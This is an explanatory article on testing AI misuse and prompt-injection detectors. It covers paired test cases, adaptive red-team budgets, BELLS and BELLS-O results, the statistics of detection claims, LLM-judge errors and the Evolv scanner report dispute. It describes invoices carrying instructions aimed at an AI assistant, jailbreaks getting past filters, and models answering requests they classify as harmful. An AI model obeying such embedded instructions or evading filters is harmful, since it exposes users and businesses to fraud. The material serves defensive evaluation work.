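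The reviewers then prepare the test cases, which they keep from the vendor so that it can't train the detector on them. They pair each harmful case with a harmless one that closely resembles it. For example, an invoice containing an instruction aimed at the AI assistant might be paired with one that asks the bank's clerk to quote the order number. Without such pairs, a filter that flags every invoice containing a request would appear to perform very well.

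The test cases should also come from several sources. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than the other tools. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the detector was picking up on the related model's style. They had a model from outside the test rewrite the 380 machine-written prompts. The Mistral detector's score fell to 94%, while the other tools' scores hardly changed.

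Before the first test, the reviewers record the detector's version and settings and keep them fixed. This prevents the vendor from repairing the product during the review and the reviewers from trying several settings and reporting only the result they prefer. A setting can matter more than the choice of product. Qwen3Guard, an openly available filter, has a middle label called "Controversial". Its larger version detected 94.9% of harmful requests when Waibl and colleagues counted that label as harmful, and would have detected 82.3% if they had not.

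Reviewers can't prevent changes to a product that runs on the vendor's servers, but they can check for them by sending the same small set of cases at the start and end of the test. If the answers differ more than they do between two runs on the same day, the vendor may have changed the product in between.

### The fixed test and the adaptive test

In a fixed test, the reviewers choose every case before they see any of the filter's responses, then run all the cases and count the results. Since they didn't select cases based on what had already got past the filter, the detection rate fairly describes how the filter handles that set, and they can run a competitor's product on the same cases. But a fixed test doesn't show what happens when a criminal changes a blocked invoice and tries again.

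In an adaptive test, the reviewers choose later cases based on the tool's earlier responses. Defences that score well on fixed tests can do much worse on adaptive ones, as He, Wang and colleagues found in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026).

An adaptive test needs a budget, which the reviewers set in advance and publish. It might allow two testers 40 hours each and 5,000 submissions in total, and let them see whether the filter blocked an invoice but not the score behind the decision. A fixed budget keeps a friendly reviewer from stopping too early and a hostile one from continuing until something gets through. Readers can also see from it what sort of attacker the testers were imitating. A criminal who can see the detector's scores, for instance, may need far fewer attempts than one who can't.

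The two results belong in separate parts of the report. If 50 of the 5,000 submissions got through, it would be wrong to say that the filter detected 99% of attacks, because many of the blocked submissions may have been small variations on an idea that was never going to work. The useful results of the adaptive test are what the testers got through and how much effort it took.

### Labels, misses and the vendor's comments

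People other than the writer of a test case need to check that it is harmful or harmless, as the writer intended. This matters most after the adaptive test, because an invoice that testers have altered until it passes the filter may no longer contain an instruction that the assistant would follow. The filter would then be right to let it through. At least two people should label the cases independently, without seeing how the filter classified them.

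Checking only the cases where the filter and the label disagree saves time, but it can only raise the filter's score, because every changed label turns a filter error into a correct answer. The checkers should therefore also review a random sample of cases where the two agreed.

Label checking takes a lot of work, and even careful projects limit it. Two of the BELLS-O researchers approved every harmful and harmless request in the main test. One researcher checked the model replies, which are longer, covering 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones and all 300 harmless ones. The team lists the lack of independent labellers as a limitation of the benchmark.

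Reviewers should report misses by category, because a detector that does well overall can still do badly in one category. In BELLS-O, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 74.1% of harmful requests overall but only 38.0% of those in the scams, manipulation and misinformation category. GPT-5.2, used as a filter, flagged 89.5% overall and 66.6% of requests about self-harm. Waibl and colleagues found 30 cases in which a tool's detection rate for a category was at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate. Each category rate is based on about 100 prompts and could be off by about nine percentage points, so a few of the 30 cases may be due to chance.

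A published report can name the category where the detector is weak without printing the cases that got through. The reviewers give those cases to the vendor privately. Customers then know where they need other protection, and criminals don't get a set of working attacks.

The vendor also sees a draft and can point out factual errors. It may notice that the reviewers tested an old version, left a recommended feature switched off or misread one of the product's labels. Such mistakes can lead reviewers to blame the product for a problem they caused. Reviewers should ask the vendor for evidence of each error and publish the corrections they make, but they should make the judgements themselves. If the vendor still disagrees with a finding, the report can include its reply. The contract determines whether the vendor can delay or block publication.

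### Retesting repairs

After the review, the vendor will usually repair the product and ask for a new test. Suppose the filter flagged 140 of 200 malicious invoices in Portuguese, and the vendor then releases an update that flags the 60 that the filter missed. Rerunning the old cases would show a rise from 70% to 100%, but the vendor has had those 60 invoices and may have adjusted the filter to recognise them specifically. On 200 new malicious invoices in Portuguese, the updated filter might flag 150, an improvement of only five percentage points.

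The new cases should come from someone who doesn't know how the vendor made the repair. They must also include harmless invoices, since the easiest way to catch more attacks is to flag more of everything. The old cases are still useful for checking that the update hasn't made the filter worse at something it used to do well.

When the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test case during the first test, including those the filter caught. The reviewers should then assume that none of the cases is still secret.

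### BELLS, the 2025 benchmark

Few published tests follow all of these steps. Two related benchmarks show what an independent fixed test can achieve. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, July 2025) presented the earlier one, BELLS. Its results come from tests run in January and February 2025, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

BELLS sorts prompts by how harmful the request is (harmless, borderline or harmful) and by whether the user asks directly or through a jailbreak. It includes 990 direct prompts, 330 at each level of harm, and the harmful ones cover 11 categories with 30 prompts each. The researchers turned these prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They kept the full set private so that vendors couldn't tune their products to it.

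They tested five specialised products and six general-purpose language models. They gave each general model a short instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. GPT-4 did best of the six:

| Tool | Harmful prompts flagged, asked directly | Harmful prompts flagged, as jailbreaks | Direct harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard (Lakera) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
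| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |

The column labels here follow the *BELLS Leaderboard* from CeSIA, the Paris AI safety centre that developed the benchmark. In the paper's own table, the headings of the two detection columns appear to be swapped. According to that table as printed, LLM Guard, which ProtectAI designed to catch jailbreaks, catches 0.2% of them. ProtectAI would probably have noticed this if it had seen a draft.

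Mariaccia and colleagues combined the three rates into a single score, on which all six general models beat all five products. They called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection, meaning that a detector needs broad language ability more than specialised training. However, the lowest-scoring general model, Mistral Large, practically tied with the product NeMo (0.825 against 0.820), and NeMo itself used GPT-3.5, a general model. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it produced the first version of the labels, before two human experts reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts. Four of the other general models, which had no such advantage, still clearly beat NeMo on the average score, although the margins of error overlap.

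LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are jailbreak detectors, so their near-zero results on direct questions don't show that they fail at what their makers claim they do. Mariaccia and colleagues included direct questions because real users misuse chatbots in many ways, which is a good reason to warn a company that has no other filter.

CeSIA reports that, on matched harmless prompts, LLM Guard flagged none of the direct ones but 80% of those written as jailbreaks. It seems to have detected the form of the prompt rather than any harm in the request. The researchers left the harmless jailbreak-style prompts out of the combined score because they considered them ambiguous. LLM Guard's combined score was 0.70. A tool that never flagged anything would score 0.5, because half of the score is for avoiding false alarms on direct harmless prompts.

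The tests also showed that general models often answer questions that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, this happened up to 30% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half the time with Mistral Large. A company could therefore block some misuse just by having the same model judge each request before answering it, though this would add delay and cost.

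### BELLS-O

The successor, BELLS-O, appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. In the conference abstract, Waibl and colleagues count 28 systems from 17 providers, five fewer systems than in the revised paper. They measured detection, false positives, delay and cost, since a filter that catches slightly more attacks may be too slow or expensive to use. The main test has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories and 300 harmless requests. For another set, the researchers applied the same 13 jailbreak techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and labelled each resulting prompt by what it asks for rather than how it looks.

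Some results from the revised paper:

| Task and tool | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Delay (seconds) | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful requests* | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| *Jailbreaks* | | | | | |
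| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |

(For jailbreaks, the delay and cost are averages that include the prompt-injection tests.)

The best specialised filters now match general models on plain harmful requests, which is surprising given the 2025 results. The choice of products may partly explain the change. Several of the five products in the earlier benchmark were made to detect jailbreaks, while BELLS-O mostly tests each specialised tool on the task it was built for and includes newer filters, such as Qwen3Guard. Specialised filters still vary widely in performance, and Google's small ShieldGemma model flagged only 18.3% of the harmful requests.

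The general models still do much better on jailbreaks. The dedicated detectors wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form, against 14.2% for the general models. PIGuard's rate was 58.5%, compared with only 0.3% in the prompt-injection tests.

Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. On jailbreaks, GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate (12.5%) than GPT-5.2 but also a lower detection rate (86.4%). A company that automatically moves its filter to the latest model may therefore lose some protection.

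The cost claims changed between versions. The abstract says specialised filters are 5 to 10 times faster and about 10 times cheaper than general models on harmful requests and replies. The revised paper still finds them about five times faster, but says their cost depends mostly on how the customer runs them. Qwen3Guard costs $0.13 per 1,000 prompts when it handles them one at a time, about twice as much as gpt-oss-120b, but about $0.004 in large batches. A specialised filter could therefore cost more than a general model for a company with little traffic, and far less for one with a lot.

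Waibl and colleagues argue against merging the four measures (detection, false positives, delay and cost) into one number, because the right balance depends on the use. The public leaderboard does merge them, with equal weights by default that users can change, according to the benchmark's documentation, CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*. A bank that checks invoices overnight should change the weights, since an extra second per invoice hardly matters to it and a missed attack could be expensive.

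BELLS-O is a fixed test that leaves out AI agents, real customer traffic, attacks that develop over several messages, and attackers who adjust to a particular filter's responses. Its rankings are a good basis for a shortlist, but a buyer who expects persistent attackers still needs an adaptive test of the shortlisted products. The test sets are available on request so that others can check the work, but if vendors train on them, later scores on those sets will mean less.

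### The NSS Labs framework

Security companies have begun to describe broader tests. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports on a white paper that NSS Labs, a security product testing company, published in March 2026 with support from AWS, Microsoft and the network security company F5. NSS Labs argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests of their guardrails. It recommends independent, adversarial tests, close to real use, of how well a system detects threats in its inputs, how well it controls the data that leave through its outputs, and what safeguards it has for AI agents.

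Two of these areas, agents and leaking data, go beyond what BELLS-O measures. The framework also covers how a company would manage failures and heavy load. This is a sensible addition to a review because a filter that receives too many documents at once may let them through unchecked or hold them all up, and a detection rate measured under light load would not reveal either problem.

Knowles describes a method but gives no results for particular products, so the framework's value will depend on who applies it and what they publish. AWS and Microsoft both sell guardrails that such tests would cover, which is a reason to check how any tests are funded.

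### If a determined tester always finds something

A skilled tester with enough time will probably get something past any detector, and vendors can object that this makes an adversarial review unfair. In BELLS-O, 17 of the 19 tools tested on jailbreaks caught less than half of the attacks that used one particular technique, even though nobody had adapted the attacks to a specific tool. If nearly every product would fail, a buyer learns almost nothing from hearing that the reviewers found a miss.

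The budget makes the result informative. Suppose the same two testers spend 80 hours in total on each of two imaginary invoice filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first miss | 2 hours | 31 hours |
| Different kinds of miss found | 12 | 4 |
| Kinds that could redirect a payment | 1 | 3 |

Both filters failed, but an attacker would have to keep trying for much longer to get anything past Filter B. The testers should count the kinds of miss rather than each miss separately, because otherwise a hundred slightly different copies of one invoice would look like a hundred weaknesses.

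As the last row shows, most of Filter A's misses would do little damage, such as making the assistant write a misleading summary, but three of Filter B's four could cost the bank money. A bank that lets its assistant prepare payments might prefer Filter A, provided the vendor fixed the one serious weakness and the fix passed a test on new cases. A bank that uses the assistant only to summarise invoices would probably choose Filter B.

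A fair comparison requires testers of equal skill and the same budget for both filters. Testers also improve with practice, so whichever filter they attack second is at a disadvantage unless they alternate between the two. An attack that gets past both filters gives the bank a reason to have a person approve large payments whichever one it buys, but doesn't help it choose between them.

A budget doesn't answer the objection completely, since real attackers may have more time or skill than the testers. Finding no serious miss in 80 hours shows only what those testers could find in that time. The weight of a single miss also depends on the vendor's claim. One miss doesn't count against a promise to flag 80% of malicious invoices, which allows for some misses, but one confirmed miss disproves a promise to stop every attack, however hard the testers worked to find it.

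## What the numbers in a detector test can support

Suppose the invoice filter flags all 50 malicious invoices in a fixed test. Its measured miss rate is 0%, but the reviewers can't conclude that it never misses. A filter that misses one malicious invoice in 30 on average would catch 50 in a row about 18% of the time.

### No misses in 50 cases

To see what a clean result rules out, the reviewers can ask how high the true miss rate could be before such a result becomes unlikely. If the filter misses a share p of these invoices, and the results are independent of one another, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

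upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 invoices, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. A filter with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of missing none of them. The approximation 3/n gives 3/50, or 6%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because none of a few patients had a side effect. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, applies the same caution to its own results. After 20 checks without a false positive, it claims only that the false-positive rate is below 13.9%, which is within the 20% tolerance set beforehand.

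The formula also gives the test size a claim requires. Kaur (2026), who works at a security vendor's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 clean results are enough to support a claim that a rate is below 1%, but 2,995 are needed for a claim that it is below 0.1%. A vendor that claims to catch 99.9% of attacks would therefore need to catch about 3,000 independent test attacks without a miss to support that claim.

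A test that finds misses leaves similar uncertainty. Suppose the vendor claims that its filter flags at least 80% of malicious invoices, and the filter flags 410 of 500, or 82%. This result is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it, because a filter with a true rate of exactly 80% would do at least that well about 14% of the time, and one slightly below 80% nearly as often. To establish the claim with 95% confidence, the filter would have to flag about 83% of the 500.

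All these limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Kaur points out that a clean test limits the failure rate in real use only if there is some reason to think the test cases resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks.

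### One rate for easy and hard attacks

Suppose a larger test has 900 easy attacks and 100 hard ones. The filter catches 891 of the easy attacks (99%) and 20 of the hard ones (20%). The vendor can truthfully report 91.1% detection (911 of 1,000), although a criminal who uses hard attacks will succeed four times in five.

The 91.1% also depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers included. The same filter would score 59.5% on a test with 500 of each, and 27.9% on one with 900 hard attacks and 100 easy ones. A customer can't use the combined rate unless the test has roughly the mix of attacks that the customer receives. Even then, the mix may change, because criminals tend to switch to whichever attacks work.

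Separate rates solve this problem, but each is based on fewer cases. The filter's 20 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. Testers who report on many categories will also find some that look bad, or good, by luck. If they publish 20 upper limits, each at 95% confidence, about one of them may be too low. They should give the number of cases next to each rate, and test a category again on new cases if an important decision depends on its rate.

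### A thousand variants of ten attacks

The formula for a clean test assumes independent results, but altered copies of one attack, such as NeuralTrust's, tend to get the same result. If testers write ten attacks and make 100 variants of each, the 1,000 results are therefore unlikely to be independent.

Statisticians measure this likeness by the within-group correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variation in results that lies between groups. If ρ is 1, all 100 variants of an attack get the same result, and the 1,000 cases are worth only ten. If ρ is 0, they are worth the full 1,000. Between these extremes, testers divide the number of cases by the "design effect":

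design effect = 1 + (cases per group − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 cases are worth 1,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 20 independent cases. Adding variants would hardly help, since even a million of each attack would be worth about 20. Adding attacks helps much more. A hundred attacks with ten variants each also make 1,000 cases, but these are worth about 182.

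This effective number describes how precisely the test measures a rate, and Kaur warns against putting it into the formula for a clean test. If the filter had caught all 1,000 cases and they were independent, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.3%. For the 1,000 variants, the beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur suggests for grouped cases, gives a limit of about 5.7%, almost the same as for 50 independent cases. This calculation assumes the correlation is known to be 0.5. When a filter catches everything, the results don't vary, so testers can't estimate the correlation from them and need a figure from earlier tests or a cautious assumption.

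Real correlations can be higher than 0.5. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, with an average correlation of 0.9 within each rule. Its thousands of questions therefore give about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a model that answers 75% correctly, the margin of error is 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if all the questions were independent, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the top three models.

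### Alerts when attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than real traffic does. This makes no difference to the detection rate or the false-positive rate, but it changes the share of alerts that are real, known as precision. The table shows a detector with 95% detection and 1% false positives checking a million events:

| Share of events that are harmful | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
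|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the last row, staff would have to check about 106 alerts to find one attack. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, drew the same conclusion about programs that detect computer break-ins. He assumed a site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a program that flagged all 20 of those records would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. Axelsson chose these numbers for illustration, but the example shows why false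 alarms usually limit such a tool more than misses do.

When 1% of cases are harmful, a tool must flag harmful cases at 99 times the rate of harmless ones for half of its alerts to be right, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violence. By the same reasoning, the required ratio is 9,999 when one case in 10,000 is harmful. The detector in the table has a ratio of 95.

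Accuracy is particularly misleading here. If one event in 10,000 is harmful, the detector in the table is right about 99.0% of the time, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

Published tests rarely address this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None varied that share. One of the study's own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. This percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

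Vendors don't know how rare attacks will be at each customer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. The bank could check only invoices that change a supplier's account number, for example, though it would then miss attacks that use other invoices. Low precision may be acceptable if staff can resolve a false alarm with one phone call and a missed attack would mean losing a large payment.

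### Small miss rates over many attempts

Even at a low miss rate, misses add up over repeated attempts, for a filter as for a chatbot's refusals. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, a criminal who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). False alarms add up too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged.

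Attempts are often not independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of malicious invoice, and the filter misses half of one kind and none of the other nine. Its average miss rate is still 5%, but the criminal's chance of success in 20 attempts now depends on what he does:

| How the criminal makes 20 attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
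|---|---|
| Independent attempts, each with a 5% chance | 64% |
| Picks one kind at random and keeps to it | 10% |
| Tries each of the ten kinds twice | 75% |

Once the sender has found the kind of invoice the filter often misses, half of his later invoices will get through. But resending an identical invoice gains him nothing if the filter always gives the same answer to the same input.

Language models usually vary their answers to the same request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and fairly old model. When the model answered each request once, no answer counted as harmful. When it answered each one 100 times, an automated check found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. The experiment tested the model's refusals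 and not a separate filter, but a test with one attempt per request would have missed the problem in either.

### What an adaptive search can prove

If the testers in an adaptive test find an invoice that gets through the filter and would redirect a payment, they have proved that the filter has a gap. They haven't measured how often real attacks would exploit it, because they kept changing the invoices until one got through. Next month, a third of criminals' invoices might exploit the gap, or none might. To estimate the share, the reviewers would need a sample of attacks collected without regard to how this filter responds to them.

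An unsuccessful search is also hard to turn into a rate. Kaur argues that a tester who makes 100 attempts, each guided by the last, has run only one trial. For a second trial, someone else has to start again without knowing what the first tester learned. If five separate testers all fail, the formula for a clean test gives an upper limit of 45% on the share of such testers who would succeed.

Like any passed review, these failures should reassure a buyer less if the same testers would often fail against a weak product too. Reviewers can check this by giving the testers a product with known weaknesses, but Kaur says AI laboratories hardly ever report the results of such a check.

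### When a program judges the results

Reviewers who test a filter together with the model behind it must decide whether each reply that gets through is harmful. There may be thousands of replies, so reviewers often use a program called a judge to make these decisions, and the judge's mistakes then affect the result.

Nguyen and colleagues used three judges on results from eight attack methods and three small models. For one method, which involved translating the requests, the judges disagreed enormously about the same 150 combinations of request and model:

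| Judge | What it counts as a successful attack | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | A reply with none of a list of refusal phrases | 144 (96.0%) |
| Trained classifier | A reply with a risk score above 0.5 | 94 (62.7%) |
| Qwen3, a language model with written criteria | A reply that doesn't refuse and is specific and convincing enough | 4 (2.7%) |

Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These replies give no help, but keyword matching counts them as successes because they contain no refusal phrase. The 96.0% therefore measures how often the model's replies contained no refusal phrase.

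The 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate of harmful replies either, because nobody had checked this Qwen3 judge against human labels. It wasn't always the strictest judge, since for another attack method it counted 56 successes out of 150 and the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that their differences are statistically significant, and their records don't fully show which replies each judge received. Still, a gap of 140 cases out of 150 is too large to ignore.

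Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate. Suppose 2% of replies are harmful, and the judge correctly labels 90% of them but also labels 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate would be 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and the filter would look worse than it is. A judge that misses harmful replies makes the filter look better, so a vendor that chooses its own judge has a reason to prefer a narrow definition of harm.

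Repeated attempts make the problem worse because they give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after examining 50 harmless replies to each. This may explain part of the disagreement in their experiment with 100 answers per request, where keyword matching found at least one success for every request and the classifier did so for 80%.

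### Six judges against human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels on two sets of replies. Of these, JADES agreed with the human labels most often on both sets, matching them on 92.3% of the 400 replies in the first and 95.2% of the 330 in the second. StrongReject, whose written criteria Nguyen and colleagues had given to Qwen3, came second on both.

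Accuracy made the weaker judges look better than they were on the second set, because people had labelled only 73 of its 330 replies as successful attacks. A judge that always answered "failed" would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it called successes matched the human labels. These percentages imply that it called 85 replies successes, correctly in 55 cases, and missed 18 real successes. The 30 false successes and 18 misses partly cancelled out, so the attack success rate it measured, 26%, was close to the human figure of 22%. A judge can therefore get the total roughly right while misjudging many individual replies.

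The makers of JADES created the first set of replies, which may have favoured their judge, but JADES also did best on the second set, which came from the makers of a competing judge. Both sets are small and entirely in English, and the human labellers sometimes disagreed with each other. Mu gave five of the six judges the same underlying language model to compare their methods fairly. A judge may do better or worse with another model, so Mu's good results for StrongReject don't validate the Qwen3 judge that Nguyen and colleagues used.

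Asking the same judge several times is a poor substitute for checking it. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item in the VerifyBench benchmark ten times. The ten ratings provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again.

### What a report must state about its judge

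Most of what readers need is information that the reviewers already have:

- **Definition of success.** The report should say whether an attack succeeds when the model doesn't refuse, when it gives useful help, or only when an agent completes a harmful action. It should also give any score threshold.
- **Version and instructions.** Readers need the judge's exact model, settings and written criteria to repeat the scoring.
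- **Unit and number of attempts.** A rate per reply differs from the share of requests with at least one harmful reply. For the second kind, the report should say how many replies the judge saw for each request.
- **Role in the attack.** Some attack programs use a judge's scores to improve their next attempt, and may learn to please the judge without getting useful help from the model. The report should say whether the same judge also produced the final score.
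- **Errors against human labels.** People should label a sample of replies from this test, without seeing the judge's decisions, and the report should give both error rates and the size of the sample. If the test covers several languages or kinds of harm, the sample should too.

With both error rates, readers can estimate the true rate themselves:

true rate = (reported rate − judge's false-positive rate) ÷ (judge's detection rate − judge's false-positive rate)

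In the earlier example, this gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 2%. But if the judge's false-positive rate were 4%, the true rate would be 3.1% with the same reported rate. People would have to label several thousand harmless replies to tell 4% from 5% reliably. For rare failures, it is therefore often better to have people check every reply the judge marks as harmful and a random sample of the rest.

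## How payment and control of publication affect a review

A correct count of a detector's misses may not help buyers if someone other than the reviewers decides what the published report contains. This happened with a weapons scanner that American schools and stadiums use at their entrances.

### The two reports on Evolv's scanner

Evolv Technologies sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to tell weapons from harmless items such as phones and keys. According to the BBC, Evolv's chief executive said in 2021 that the company had tens of thousands of signatures for "all the weapons that are out there".

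In October 2021, the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Invited experts scored it against a list of requirements. NCS4 publishes the results of such tests to help venue managers decide what to buy. It released its report in March 2022 with an overall score of 2.84 out of 3, and Evolv publicised the report as validation by a "trusted, fully independent third party".

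Evolv kept a longer version private. IPVM, a company that analyses security products, obtained it through a public records request, among more than 1,000 pages of documents. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* and NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* describe what the public version left out.

| | Public report (25 pages) | Private report (52 pages) |
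|---|---|---|
| Metal weapons | One average score, 2.7 out of 3 | Separate scores for eight tests |
| Knives | No separate result | 1.3 out of 3; just over half detected, and some knives never |
| Micro-compact pistols | No separate result | 92% detected |
| Evaluators' advice on knives | Left out | Be fully open with potential customers about the results |

IPVM reports the knife detection rate as 53% and NBC Chicago reports it as 58%, although both took it from the private report. A reader of the public report couldn't have guessed either figure. If the 2.7 is a plain average of the eight scores, the other seven averaged about 2.9, so the very poor result for knives lowered the average by only about 0.2. The result was even harder to see in the overall score, which gave knife detection no more weight than a red icon on the operator's tablet that signals a lost connection.

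The result for pistols is less certain. NBC Chicago reports two missed passes, which at a 92% detection rate would mean about 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

### Payment, criteria and drafts

A draft agreement that IPVM obtained names Evolv as the test's "sponsor", at a fixed price. The documents give no amount, but two people familiar with the costs estimated it at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 lunches, listed at $10,000 each. NCS4's public report didn't mention the payments, and neither did Evolv when it called NCS4 fully independent.

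Evolv also wrote much of the list of requirements for the test. NCS4 sent Evolv a template in July 2021, and Evolv returned a first draft three weeks later and the final version the day before the test. When NCS4's training director found the list "a bit on the short side", he invited Evolv to add features that it often showed in demonstrations. NCS4 usually requires a product to reach a stated detection rate, but according to IPVM, the requirement for knives on this list didn't include one.

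Evolv received the draft report in December, and one of its executives replied that the results "appear lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts. Evolv suggested, among other changes, saying that umbrellas and similar items "may" cause false alerts instead of "will". The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score, but it changed another, which Evolv had called low, from 2.0 to "N/A".

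### What Evolv and NCS4 replied

IPVM calls the public report "marketing disguised as research", and both organisations dispute IPVM's account. Evolv's marketing chief said that the company had never asked for changes to the scores, which appears to conflict with her own request about the audible alarm. She also said that individual evaluators had approved any changes to their comments.

NCS4 said that Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and that NCS4 had controlled the original document and hadn't edited any ratings. It said it had dropped the 2.0 rating because the evaluators hadn't observed that function well enough. IPVM points out that all three evaluators had rated the function in the original draft.

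NCS4 added that its reports record observations and are not "a validation of capabilities". That fairly describes a short exercise at a stadium, but Evolv had advertised the report as such a validation.

Evolv defended keeping the full report private by arguing that a detailed public version would show people how to get weapons past the scanner. This is partly right, since a list of the knives the scanner misses would help an attacker. But a school deciding whether to search bags as well needs to know that the scanner missed nearly half the knives in a test, and NCS4 could have published that rate without saying which knives got through. Evolv did offer the full report to customers and prospective customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, but a school had to know to ask for it.

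### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In 2024, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had deceptively advertised that its scanner would detect all weapons. It also alleged that Evolv had made misleading comparisons with metal detectors on accuracy, speed, false alarms and labour costs. In one of its examples, a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner in October 2022 and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. (The FTC's announcement doesn't say whether this means half of the alarms or half of the people scanned.)

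According to NBC Chicago, the FTC's complaint also alleged that Evolv hadn't told the public that it helped to draft the NCS4 test and report, and that it had removed negative information about the scanner's ability to detect certain weapons. These are allegations, although NBC Chicago's headline uses the word "finds".

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, as Workado did over its AI-text detector. Evolv's interim chief executive told the BBC that the case was about past marketing language and that the FTC hadn't challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The proposed order, which needed a judge's approval, would let certain schools cancel their contracts and bar Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, or "testing, or the results of any testing". Under the order as the FTC summarises it, Evolv could still pay for a test and suggest edits to the report, provided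 that it describes the test truthfully.

### Six ways to influence a review

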